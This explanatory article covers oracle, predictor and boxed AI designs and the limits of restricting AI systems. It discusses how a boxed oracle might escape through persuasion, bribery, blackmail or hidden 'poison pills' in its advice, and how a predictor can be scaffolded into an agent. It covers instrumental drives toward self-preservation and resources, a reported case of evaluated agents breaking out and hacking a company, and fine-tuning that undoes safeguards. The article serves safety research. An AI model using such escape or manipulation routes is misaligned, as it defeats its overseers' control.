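# Oracle and predictor-only AI: how restricting a system to a narrow task limits its capability

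## Oracles, predictors and the ways to restrict an AI system

An oracle is an artificial intelligence (AI) system whose only action is to answer questions. Researchers have long discussed oracles as a way to use a machine more capable than people without letting it act in the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name, according to the *Oracle AI* wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning. Some related proposals with the same aim would build a system that only forecasts, or one that works out plans and leaves people to carry them out. Others would let a system see only part of the world, or plan only as far as the end of a short task. Each restriction would make a system less useful in the hope of making it safer, and researchers disagree about how much usefulness would be lost and how much safety gained.

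Commercial development has mostly moved toward less restricted systems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes leading companies as increasingly focused on generalist agents, which plan and act on their own across almost all tasks that people perform.

### Four kinds of system

Suppose a hospital has three drugs, A, B and C, for one disease, and records of the patients who have taken them. Its doctors ask an AI system which drug will work best.

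A predictor outputs probabilities or forecasts, and its developers train it only for accuracy. It might return a 50% chance of recovery with drug A, 57% with B and 45% with C. An oracle answers the question it is asked. If doctors asked which drug gives the best chance of recovery, it would answer "drug B". A tool AI computes and displays information or plans, and leaves every action to people. It might show a plan for a trial with 100 patients on each drug, beside two cheaper plans, with the likely result of each plan. An agent chooses its outputs for the effects they will have. If it had the means, it would order the drugs, enrol the patients and start the trial itself.

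The difference between a tool and an agent can be small. *Tools versus agents* quotes Holden Karnofsky, a critic of early work on AI risk, who describes both as calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. The tool then summarises the calculation for a user, while the agent carries out the action.

The word "oracle" describes what a system does and leaves open how it works inside. *Superintelligence 15*, a summary of a chapter in a book by Bostrom, describes two kinds of oracle. One is a tool with no agent-like character, and the other is a rational agent that can act only by answering. A pocket calculator counts as a narrow oracle. If a hospital asks an oracle of the agent kind which drug to use, it might print "drug B" because B is the best drug, or because that answer leads to some later result that its goals favour. The doctors would see the same answer in either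 case.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a test for agency that considers more than a system's output. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. One example is a mouse that starts in the middle of an icy strip of three squares. The mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right finds the cheese 70% of the time and going left 30%. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn of the change, the mouse switches direction. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block it is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

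The hospital's managers might run the test by announcing that they will fund a trial only if some drug has a forecast above 60%. A predictor would still return 57% for drug B, but an agent whose goal requires a trial would have a reason to return 61%.

The test gives an awkward result for systems that have stopped learning. A thermostat does not adapt when someone rewires the heater to cool the room, though its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They treat most trained AI systems the same way, because the training process adapts but the finished system usually does not. Judging whether a predictor is safely free of goals thus requires looking at its training as well as its answers.

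Industry and government use "agent" more loosely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can make plans, handle tasks of many uncertain steps, and interact with its surroundings with little or no human oversight. A system that can only print a letter is not an agent by that definition, though it may well be one by the definition of Kenton and colleagues.

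Some writers doubt that a capable oracle could lack goals. LessWrong summarises an informal argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. He argues that very few of the beliefs a system could hold are correct, so something in it must search for the correct ones. That search has a goal, which more computing power would serve, so the oracle has a reason to acquire more. The argument works only if the search extends from computing an answer to changing the world so that answers come more easily. Bengio and colleagues deny that training for accuracy makes the search extend in this way. In their account, a classifier that fits its probabilities to observations has no preference about what happens, whereas one whose designers give one class double weight does. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction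 in terms of agents, arguing that a system can forecast how agents plan and deceive without choosing its forecasts to bring about an outcome.

### Probabilities, rewards and training

Many predictor designs use Bayes' rule, which turns a prior (the probabilities before the data) into a posterior (the probabilities after it). Suppose drug B helps either 60% or 40% of patients, the prior gives each rate a probability of one half, and seven of the first ten patients recover. That result is about five times as likely under the 60% rate as under the 40% rate, because (0.6/0.4)⁴ ≈ 5.06. The posterior probability of the 60% rate is 5.06/6.06, or about 0.84. Weighting the two rates by their posterior probabilities gives the next patient a 57% chance of recovery, which is the forecast the predictor returned above.

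The choice of prior matters more when the possible theories are more varied than two recovery rates. Bengio and colleagues favour a prior that shrinks exponentially with the number of bits it takes to state a theory. If each extra bit halves the weight, a theory ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. They also value averaging for safety, because a system that settled on one theory might miss a danger that another theory predicts. If two theories fit the data equally well and only one implies that a drug is poisonous, the average still includes that risk. Nobody can average over every theory in practice, so developers would have to train a neural network to approximate the result.

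Reinforcement learning works differently. It trains a system through reward, a number that scores what the system does. An episode is a stretch of interaction with a definite end, such as one drug trial from the first patient to the last. The quantity to maximise is usually the discounted sum of future rewards,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a sense of scale: with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86, and after 17 steps for 0.84. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and Murphy calls such an agent completely myopic. Safety researchers also use "myopic" for a system whose choices depend only on reward within the current question or episode, however many steps that takes.

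Today's general-purpose models go through both kinds of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers first pretrain a model on billions or trillions of examples, which for a language model mostly means predicting the next piece of text. They then post-train it, often with reinforcement learning that rewards answers people prefer, or answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and code. A model fresh from pretraining is close to a predictor, although it predicts text rather than recovery rates. Few people use a model at that stage. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, developers now train all major general-purpose models with reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning.

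Developers then often add a scaffold, which is ordinary code that calls the model repeatedly and may act on its answers. The scaffold can supply memory, a web browser and a running list of goals. Much of what companies sell as AI agents is a model inside a scaffold.

### Why goals lead to other goals

Much of the worry about agents concerns instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help it achieve something else. Omohundro (2016) gives the example of a chess robot in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. A robot whose goal is to play good chess has a reason to prevent people from turning it off, because it can't play chess while it is off. Omohundro's earlier *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) extends the reasoning to resources, since the same robot would benefit from more computing power, and from money for chess books and tutors.

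*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) generalizes this as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals would help with such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Self-preservation is one example, but Bostrom's argument for it requires a final goal that extends some way into the future, a condition that matters for restricted systems. An agent with the goal of finding the best drug over five years gains from a larger budget, more patients and not being shut down during that time. These would help it much less if its goal were complete once it had printed a letter this afternoon.

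The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow disputes how widely the thesis applies. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes that a superintelligent agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and uses decision theory to work out which choices become more likely. Gallow finds modest biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards choices that open up more choices later, but no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources. Gallow argues in part that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. For example, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would lose time by gathering resources first.

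Random desires are a poor model of a trained system, though, and the case for concern is stronger when it is based on how systems are trained. Bengio and colleagues consider training that maximises the sum of future rewards. A system that has learned to pursue that sum gets more reward if it keeps running, whatever its task, and more still if it can seize control of the reward mechanism. Their argument depends on the system having learned to pursue reward over a long future, which several of the restricted designs are meant to prevent.

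The experimental evidence is weaker than the theory. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could lead to a loss of human control. It rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious limits. The rating is not an estimate of probability. None of the studies showed convincingly that its results would apply to real use. The review covers systems from mid-2025 or earlier, so the rating is a poor guide to current models.

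### What designers can restrict

Six parts of a system, or of its use, are open to restriction.

| Restriction | In the drug example | How it may lower danger | How it may lower capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output channel | The system can print only A, B or C | It has fewer ways to influence people or machines | It cannot give doses, reasons or warnings |
| Inputs | It sees patient records but no news and nothing about the staff | It knows less about the people it might influence | It misses last week's report of a contaminated batch |
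| Training data | It learns only from chemistry and trial records | It has less chance to learn persuasion or hacking | It lacks general knowledge that would help with odd cases |
| Commanded task | Operators order a general system only to forecast | It has less occasion to act, if it obeys | Its other skills go unused |
| Planning horizon | Its reward ends when the answer arrives | It gains little from later resources or survival | It plans badly for trials that pay off years later |
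| Training objective | Training rewards accurate forecasts, not recoveries | It gets no reward for steering events | It gets no practice at carrying out a plan |

Boxing, the best-known restriction on output, isolates a system so that it can affect the world only through a monitored channel. Designers can narrow the channel further, and *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) mentions an oracle that may answer only yes or no. A boxed system could still get out by influencing the people who read its answers. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, list bribery, blackmail and feigned benevolence among the ways it might get itself released.

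Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the range of actions open to the system), and they sort restrictions by which of these each one reduces. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be highly intelligent but have no affordances. A narrow output channel reduces affordances, narrow training data reduces intelligence, and a changed objective or time horizon is meant to reduce goal-directedness. They argue that removing any one of the three would prevent most kinds of loss of control. But each is a matter of degree, and a useful oracle must be able to output something, so their design limits both affordances and goal-directedness.

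### Three separate questions

Arguments about restricted systems often conflate three questions: what the system can do to the world, how well it scores on its task, and what it could do if someone lifted the restriction. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues provide useful terms for the first and third. Contextual capabilities are what a system could do now, with the affordances it has. Absolute capabilities are what it could do given any affordances. A chatbot in cold storage has the absolute capability to chat but not the contextual one. Reachable capabilities lie between the two and include whatever the system could do after gaining further affordances by its own actions. Their example is a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web, and so can find a calculator.

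Now suppose the hospital compares two systems that can each print only A, B or C. One is a small statistical model of patient records. The other is a general agent that could also design drugs, write software and persuade people, but operators have restricted it to the same task. The general agent is called the underlying agent of the restricted system. The hospital tests both systems on 100 past cases in which it knows the best drug, and each picks correctly in 80 of them.

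The two systems have equal scores and equal power over patients, and that power depends largely on how the hospital uses the letter. If the hospital treats 10,000 people a year and follows the letter without checking, about 1,200 fewer patients recover each year when a system prints C and B is best, at the rates forecast above. If the doctors run their own trial first, the same wrong letter does far less harm, even though both systems' scores and abilities are unchanged.

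If the restriction is lifted and both systems get an internet connection and a budget, the statistical model does nothing new, but the general agent could order the trial or pursue some other goal. In the terms of Sharkey and colleagues, the agent's contextual capabilities have grown while its absolute capabilities have stayed the same.

The score can rank the two systems in the wrong order. The general agent might have worked out that drug B suits younger patients and drug A older ones, but it cannot express this in a single-letter answer. Or the operators might have phrased the question badly. If the agent scored 70 for either reason, the hospital would rate it below the statistical model and might conclude that it needs less supervision.

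A system can also lose its restriction without any change to the model. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn the non-agentic design they propose into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal, and using a scaffold to carry out the answers. At the hospital, the predictor and a short program could together run the trial if the program requested new forecasts each morning, ordered whichever drug ranked highest, and added the day's results to the next query.

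## The boxed question-answering system of 2012

A general agent that may only print a letter is a small version of an oracle. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, researchers at the University of Oxford, examined ways to use and control oracles in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Armstrong's companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, discusses many of the same precautions and recommends that research on highly intelligent AI aim for oracles.

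The design takes into account that the oracle may be far more intelligent than its users and have goals that conflict with theirs. Armstrong groups the precautions into capability control, which limits what the oracle can do or learn; motivational control, which is meant to give it harmless goals; and checks, which are meant to catch it misbehaving.

### Isolation and short answers

Armstrong's minimum precaution is to confine the computer physically. It would sit in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, with no robot arms and as little control as possible over moving parts, so that it could not start to manufacture things. Developers could bury it in a concrete bunker and surround it with explosives for a human gatekeeper to set off. Armstrong prefers simple barriers to sophisticated ones, because an AI might hack an advanced electronic lock but could not break down a wall without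 limbs. Isolation can fail in practice. In July 2026, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents broke out of an evaluation and hacked another company, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by two researchers at the evaluator METR and one at Redwood Research.

Developers can also limit how much information leaves the box. If the oracle can answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", each answer carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, so the oracle would need to answer many questions to manipulate anyone. A probability given to three figures has roughly 1,000 possible values and carries up to 10 bits. Armstrong considers the longer answer riskier but notes that it may save follow-up questions.

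That saving matters because useful advice also takes up bits. At eight bits a character, a hospital would need about 10,000 three-way answers to extract a one-page treatment plan of 2,000 characters. Those answers would let as much information out of the box as printing the page would. Short answers therefore protect best when the useful answer is also short. Later researchers developed this idea into formal designs. Even then, an oracle can push people in a direction it chooses if they always follow its advice.

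Another precaution is to reset the oracle to the same state after each answer. This would stop it from carrying a plan over from one question to the next, but a doctor consulting it, for example, would have to supply the whole case history each time. Developers could also run the oracle on a virtual machine inside another virtual machine, so that if it escaped the inner one, it would still be in a simulated computer. Armstrong expects less from limiting the oracle's inputs, since a superintelligent system could infer a great deal from any question.

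### Giving the oracle safe aims

Developers already understand isolation fairly well, and Armstrong sees more room for progress in motivation. But the aims that are easiest to give an AI are the hardest to verify.

Even simple-looking direct rules contain terms that are hard to define. "Stay in the box" requires a definition of the oracle that covers its copies, near-copies and any program that behaves like it. It also requires a definition of staying in that allows waste heat to leave the box but forbids a laser beam that cuts through a wall. Time needs a fixed definition too. A rule might permit painlessly killing a person who would die within a microsecond anyway, if this achieved some other good. That rule would become far more dangerous if the oracle could redefine millennia as seconds.

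Reinforcement learning avoids the need to write these definitions down. People reward acceptable behaviour, and the system may learn a concept that nobody could spell out. But developers can't easily tell which concept it has learned, or whether it will apply that concept the same way after training. The oracle also gets practice in social engineering, because it earns rewards by modelling the people who give them. This problem is no longer hypothetical, because developers now use reinforcement learning to post-train models.

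The third method is to write a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. Checking that a system follows such a function would be easier than interpreting the results of reinforcement learning, but nobody knows how to write a safe one. Armstrong suggests some partial measures. One is a steep discount rate. With a discount factor of 0.5 per hour, a reward that arrives a day later counts for about one seventeen-millionth as much as an immediate one. Another, called utility indifference, would make the oracle indifferent to a chosen event, such as the explosives going off or the effect of its answer on people.

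### Checking the answers

Armstrong proposes testing a random sample of the oracle's answers, chosen only after it has given them. An oracle that could predict which questions people would test could be truthful on those alone. If testers check 1,000 answers and find no errors, the oracle's error rate is probably below 0.3%, however many questions it has answered, because an oracle that was wrong 0.3% of the time would pass the test only about 5% of the time.

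The method is much weaker against rare, deliberate harm. If one answer in a million is disastrous, a sample of 1,000 has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of including such an answer. The estimate also covers only questions that people could solve themselves given enough time. An oracle limited to those questions could save people a lot of work, but could not tell them anything they couldn't eventually work out themselves.

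Users could instead put the same question to several oracles that cannot communicate. A lie would succeed only if all of them told the same one, which is unlikely if their motives differ and none knows the others' motives. But this precaution works badly with very short answers. A yes-or-no question has only one false answer, so any two oracles that lie will agree. Longer answers make the comparison more informative, but they give each oracle more opportunity to manipulate its readers.

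Armstrong has little faith in traps, such as leaving forbidden computing resources within the oracle's reach to see whether it takes them. Traps may reveal bad behaviour early in development, but a superintelligent system would recognise them.

### Is a safe oracle easier to build?

Armstrong's main argument for oracles is that people with very different values would agree on what a safe one should do. Libertarians, communists, environmentalists and neo-Nazis would each want an autonomous AI to share their values, but they would all want a safe oracle to stay in its box and answer accurately.

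Armstrong then uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given description, as a rough measure of difficulty. A safe general AI needs a long description of human values, which a safe oracle can do without. Armstrong therefore estimates that the general AI is many orders of magnitude harder to build than the oracle, but warns against taking the measure too literally.

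By this argument, the builders agree on an aim, but they would still have to specify it, and the trouble with "stay in the box" suggests that specifying it is hard. Armstrong also writes that finding a fully safe utility function is not much simpler for an oracle, and that anyone who found one could probably build a safe autonomous AI too. An oracle is therefore easier to make safe mainly if its safety can rest on isolation and limited questions rather than on perfect motives.

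Wording a question can also require specifying values. Suppose the managers of a hospital ask how to reduce the number of patients who die in the building. "Stop admitting the very ill" would be an accurate but terrible answer. The managers could add conditions, but these would exclude only the bad answers that somebody had thought of. If they instead wanted the oracle to work out what they would accept, it would need a detailed model of their values and a reason to respect them, which Armstrong's argument was supposed to avoid.

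This reply is weaker when the question is closed. If doctors ask which of three drugs gives the highest recovery rate after six months in a defined group of patients, Hitler and Gandhi could accept the same answer. Doctors also see the answer before anyone acts on it, so they have a chance to notice that they asked the wrong question. The oracle is thus easier to make safe partly because people ask it to do less. The reply is strongest when users want a plan that they could neither devise nor check, and such plans are a large part of what a superintelligent oracle would be for.

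In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky had already doubted that builders could leave values out of an oracle. He asked whether it would consider the consequences of its answers, and whether it would care about them as its users do. He thought the best possible oracle would check the distant effects of its answers and refuse to give harmful ones. Its builders would first have to solve the hard problems of making an autonomous AI safe, and he was unsure how much safety they would then add by restricting it to answering questions.

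### Advice as a form of action

An oracle that cannot act directly can still act through the people who follow its advice. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, one reader imagines a user who asks how to harvest grain more efficiently. The oracle recommends a robot and supplies the program to run it. When the user runs the program, code from the oracle is running outside the box. The oracle's owners could ban every question that involves computers, but the commenter points out that the oracle could then answer questions about less and less of the world.

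Another commenter compares two rooms that answer scientific questions passed in on slips of paper, one containing an oracle and the other a team of scientists. If both return the same answers, the commenter argues, the oracle adds no new kind of risk, and people remain responsible for how they use what they learn. A critic replies that the answers might differ. Scientists who noticed that a new protein could destroy the world would probably not propose it, whereas an oracle might mention only that it met the request. The critic's argument is stronger where users cannot recognise a dangerous answer themselves. Armstrong describes a deliberate version of this problem, in which the oracle supplies brilliant technology with undetectable "poison pills".

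People might also come to depend on an oracle that never deceived them. Suppose a hospital uses one for ten years, closes its trial unit and stops employing statisticians. Switching the oracle off would then harm patients, even if the managers had begun to distrust it. Armstrong warns that an oracle could become so important to the economy or society that nobody would dare turn it off, whatever it did. A gatekeeper with a detonator would then give little protection.

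Persuasion is the danger Armstrong stresses most. An advanced oracle could offer its gatekeeper a world without poverty, war or disease, so an altruistic gatekeeper might be as easy to tempt as a selfish one. The oracle could also exploit rivalries between people and find the argument most likely to persuade each of them.

### The AI-box experiments

Yudkowsky tried to show the power of persuasion through role-play. He played an AI in a box, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper who could let it out. They communicated only by text. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, an account of a later game, summarises the official rules. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for two hours and loses by knowingly agreeing to release the AI. The person playing the AI cannot offer real bribes or make real threats.

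In *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), Yudkowsky reports five games. He won the first two, for $10 and $20, against people who had said that no argument could persuade them to let him out. Others then offered thousands of dollars if he could persuade them too. He won the first of these three games, lost the next two and stopped playing.

The games are weak evidence about real gatekeepers. The five volunteers were not a random sample, and even if they had been, three successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Yudkowsky thought that the three who offered large sums were mainly curious, and nothing terrible would follow from letting him out. The players also agreed to keep their conversations secret, because Yudkowsky did not want others to say that they would have responded differently. Nobody else can therefore examine what persuaded the gatekeepers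 or judge whether it would work outside a game.

The rules also remove some obvious defences. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes a later game that the AI's player lost. One commenter on it would respond to a real AI by thinking overnight and consulting other people, which the game forbids. But a superintelligent AI might also be far more persuasive than Yudkowsky, and it could make real offers. Later games have had mixed results. Tuxedage's *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports two wins and proposes changes to the rules. The wins show that an ordinary person at a keyboard can sometimes persuade someone who has firmly resolved to say no. That is a good reason not to leave the decision to a single gatekeeper, but the wins don't show how often a committee with time to think would give in.

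### Does answering questions require goals?

A more basic objection, from Yudkowsky, is that a powerful oracle needs goals in order to decide how to think. People who propose oracles often say that a system which only answers questions needs no goals. But the oracle has to choose which information to seek, which methods to try and which of the countless possible answers to return, and it may also have to improve its own code. This is a fuller version of Yudkowsky's argument about the search for correct beliefs. He compares the oracle with a person who is asked the time and says "7:30". The answer depends on a watch the person bought for the purpose and on skills the person began learning as an infant, even though giving it seems to involve no goal.

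Some proponents would let the oracle have a goal but impose an infinite penalty for affecting anything except through its answers. Yudkowsky points out that a running computer always affects its surroundings. Even a spinning hard disk exerts a tiny gravitational pull on objects outside the room. Every option would therefore carry the infinite penalty, and the oracle would have no basis for choosing among them.

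A commenter named Shane suggested a more passive machine that would take in data, update a huge probability distribution and stop. People would then read their forecasts from the distribution. Shane compared the machine to GZIP, a file compression program, because good compression depends on good prediction. The machine would follow a fixed procedure and have no reason to acquire more computers.

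Yudkowsky answered that the danger depends on which procedures the machine may use. If it searched through arbitrary programs for the best predictor, it might find and run one that contained a self-improving AI. Shane agreed this could be a problem and limited the proposal to methods such as context tree weighting, which predicts the next symbol by averaging over many simple models of the symbols before it. Yudkowsky then asked whether the machine could discover Newton's laws. Shane thought the machine might approximate their effects with another fixed method, and that it could make money by finding patterns in financial markets. He accepted that it might still fall short of what Yudkowsky meant by an oracle.

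Yudkowsky is right that a capable oracle must choose among computations, but a system can do this without choosing among outcomes in the world. Another commenter notes that Google's search engine performs a complex task without being a general problem-solver instructed to search. The exchange leaves open whether a system can search widely enough to make new discoveries without also finding programs that pursue goals of their own. Shane's machine avoids this risk by searching less widely, which limits what it can discover.

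### What computability theory rules out

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that total containment is impossible in principle. They show that no procedure, Harm(R, D), can decide correctly and in finite time, for any program R and any input D, whether running R on D will harm people. Their proof relates this task to the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can solve the halting problem.

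The argument takes any program T and input I, and builds a new program in two steps:

1. Run T on I, in isolation from the world.
2. When T stops, run a routine that harms people.

The new program causes harm if and only if T stops. A procedure that could always determine whether the new program is harmful could therefore always determine whether T stops, which contradicts Turing's result. To apply this to a superintelligent machine, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can simulate any program and that its programming language includes an instruction that harms people.

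The theorem rules out a single test that works for every program, but it may still be possible to prove that a particular program is safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers can likewise predict what a program will do if it only prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. They could also design an advanced AI so that it does not run arbitrary programs, in which case the assumption about superintelligent machines would not hold.

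Alfonseca and colleagues also use a demanding definition of containment, which requires a control strategy to block a program when it would cause harm and allow it otherwise. The theorem does not rule out a more cautious strategy, in which a hospital blocks every program it has not proved safe. The hospital would sometimes block a harmless program and lose some useful answers. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods might work with a small rate of error.

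Much of the difficulty with an oracle lies outside its code. In the proof, harm is an instruction that a program carries out, but the letter B does nothing until a doctor acts on it. Even if the hospital proved that its software always stops within an hour and prints only A, B or C, it would not know whether the recommended drug was safe.

A proof about a particular system also has to remain valid as the system changes. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose building safety into a system's architecture and guaranteeing that it always stops after a finite number of steps. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that developers could in principle verify one fixed, finite system of this kind, though the computation might take impractically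 long. The guarantee may not hold if the system rewrites itself, and no general procedure can decide whether the next change will preserve it. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behavior has stopped changing, and classes such systems as narrow. An oracle that operators reset after every answer does not fit this classification well, because it stays the same from one question to the next but might still answer questions on any subject.

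## Restricting what a system can observe or learn from

Most precautions for a boxed oracle limit its outputs, but developers can also limit the information it receives, by giving the trained system few observations or by removing certain subjects from its training data. Either limit fails if the system can infer the missing facts, and researchers disagree about how much a very intelligent system could infer from very little information.

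### What a question gives away

In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong expects little from limiting an oracle's inputs because nobody can tell how much a given input reveals. An ideal reasoner would favour explanations with low Kolmogorov complexity. People cannot compute that weighting, and a superintelligent system would approximate it better than they can. It might therefore infer things from a question that the people who wrote it did not know they had revealed. Armstrong expects input limits to help mainly when users compare the answers of several oracles, because each oracle should know as little as possible about the others.

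*That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Yudkowsky, dramatises the same idea, with humans in the position of a boxed AI and aliens in the position of its owners. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, astronomers see stars brighten or dim one after another, a second apart. The changes form a message of 4,194,304 bits that takes about a month and a half to arrive. People work out that it is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. More pictures follow at ten-year intervals, and after four of them people can predict the fifth almost exactly. Over a much longer period, they learn that slow and rather stupid aliens are running the universe as a simulation. They persuade the aliens to connect them to a network, and escape.

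Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence reasoning by Bayes' rule and watching a falling apple through a webcam would consider general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It might still think Newton's older theory more likely. He adds that one frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

### Three frames of a falling apple

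Yudkowsky accepts that data limit what anyone can infer. On average, one more bit cannot eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. To see why, suppose that every hypothesis predicts the next bit with certainty, and that the hypotheses predicting a 1 have a total probability of p. A 1 then arrives with probability p and eliminates 1 − p of the probability, while a 0 arrives with probability 1 − p and eliminates p. The expected loss is

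p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p),

which is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. Twenty bits of the most informative kind can thus pick out one hypothesis from 2²⁰, or about a million. An uncompressed video frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits a pixel, contains about 7.4 million bits. By this measure, three frames could distinguish between an enormous number of theories.

But the bits help only where the theories disagree. Suppose theories T₁ and T₂ both predict the same k bits of data, D. Bayes' rule then multiplies the probability of each by the same factor, and

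P(T₁ | D) / P(T₂ | D) = P(T₁) / P(T₂),

however large k is. For an apple that falls one metre, Newton's theory and general relativity differ by roughly a billionth of a metre at most, while a pixel might cover a millimetre. Both theories therefore predict the same frames. If general relativity takes 20 more bits to state and each extra bit halves the prior, it starts with about a millionth of the probability of Newton's theory. It would still have a millionth after three frames, or after three million like them.

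Yudkowsky's wording is compatible with this result, since he says only that the system would consider general relativity. The system would have no reason to believe the theory, though, and would have many other unlikely theories to consider.

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, argued in 2023 that even Newton's law of gravity would be out of reach. The law holds that all masses attract each other, but two apples on video fall side by side without visibly approaching each other. To an observer who knew nothing about the Earth, that would be evidence against the law. Two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of about 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds this would move each apple about a billionth of a metre (titotal gives a tenth of that, apparently through an arithmetical slip). A gentle breeze pushes on an apple about ten billion times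 as hard. Nor would more video necessarily average out the wind, because two apples near each other alter the flow of air between them.

Other theories explain the fall more simply. The ground might exert the same pull on everything, or the camera might be on a spaceship that is speeding up. To explain the fall by Newton's law, the system would have to assume an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view. The spaceship is especially hard to rule out, because Einstein built general relativity on the principle that nobody in a small closed cabin can tell steady acceleration from gravity. Physicists needed astronomical evidence, such as the orbit of Mercury and the bending of starlight near the Sun, to choose between Einstein's theory and Newton's. titotal also asks readers to study pictures of an apple and some grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics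 made without either theory, so a system that deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about how they were made.

titotal is right about what a few frames can establish, but a useful oracle would receive far more than that, as titotal acknowledges. The argument about k bits also gives a rule for input limits in general: they hide a fact only if the inputs would look the same whether or not the fact were true. For example, a hospital's patient records might be identical whether or not its night guard has gambling debts, in which case no amount of intelligence could find the debts in them. But if the records show the time of each entry, an oracle could probably work out when the staff change shifts. The hospital would have to check every such secret against every input, and Armstrong's objection is that people can't do this reliably.

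Trained neural networks can fall far short of the ideal reasoner in this dispute. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on AI and scientific discovery, describes a test by Sendhil Mullainathan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues. They gave a model data from many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. Although the data contained evidence for a single law of gravity, the model came up with a different, incorrect law for each system.

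### Deleting a subject before training

Developers who train a language model from scratch can withhold a subject by deleting text about it from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) with biology related to weapons, using fairly harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

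O'Brien and colleagues filtered documents in two stages. A program first searched each document for technical terms taken from 24,453 relevant documents, and flagged any that contained at least two. A small language model then judged whether the flagged documents were about the unwanted subject. The strictest version skipped the second stage and deleted every flagged document, which removed about 8% of documents from the main phase of training and 9% from a shorter final phase. Even with both stages, filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

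The filtered models lost much of the targeted knowledge. They scored close to chance on a test based on the probability a model assigned to each answer separately. They also did worse than an unfiltered model on multiple-choice questions, though they kept some knowledge or skill at guessing. Their scores in other subjects, common sense and reading comprehension did not appear to fall overall. However, these models were weak for their time, and standard tests might miss some of the harm from deleting so many documents.

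The missing information was easy to supply in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and gave the models each question with the summary that contained its answer. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well. The filtered models could still read and use the facts they had not been trained on, so one with a web browser could look up what its developers had filtered out. A user with the same browser could also find the text, and might gain little from the model. But an oracle that reasons better than its users might draw conclusions from the text that they could not.

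Another technique, called circuit breaking, disrupts a trained model's internal processing of a subject. It stopped models from using the supplied summaries, but further training, known as fine-tuning, could undo it. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant text, whereas a few hundred steps can usually undo safeguards added after training. None of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a summary in the prompt.

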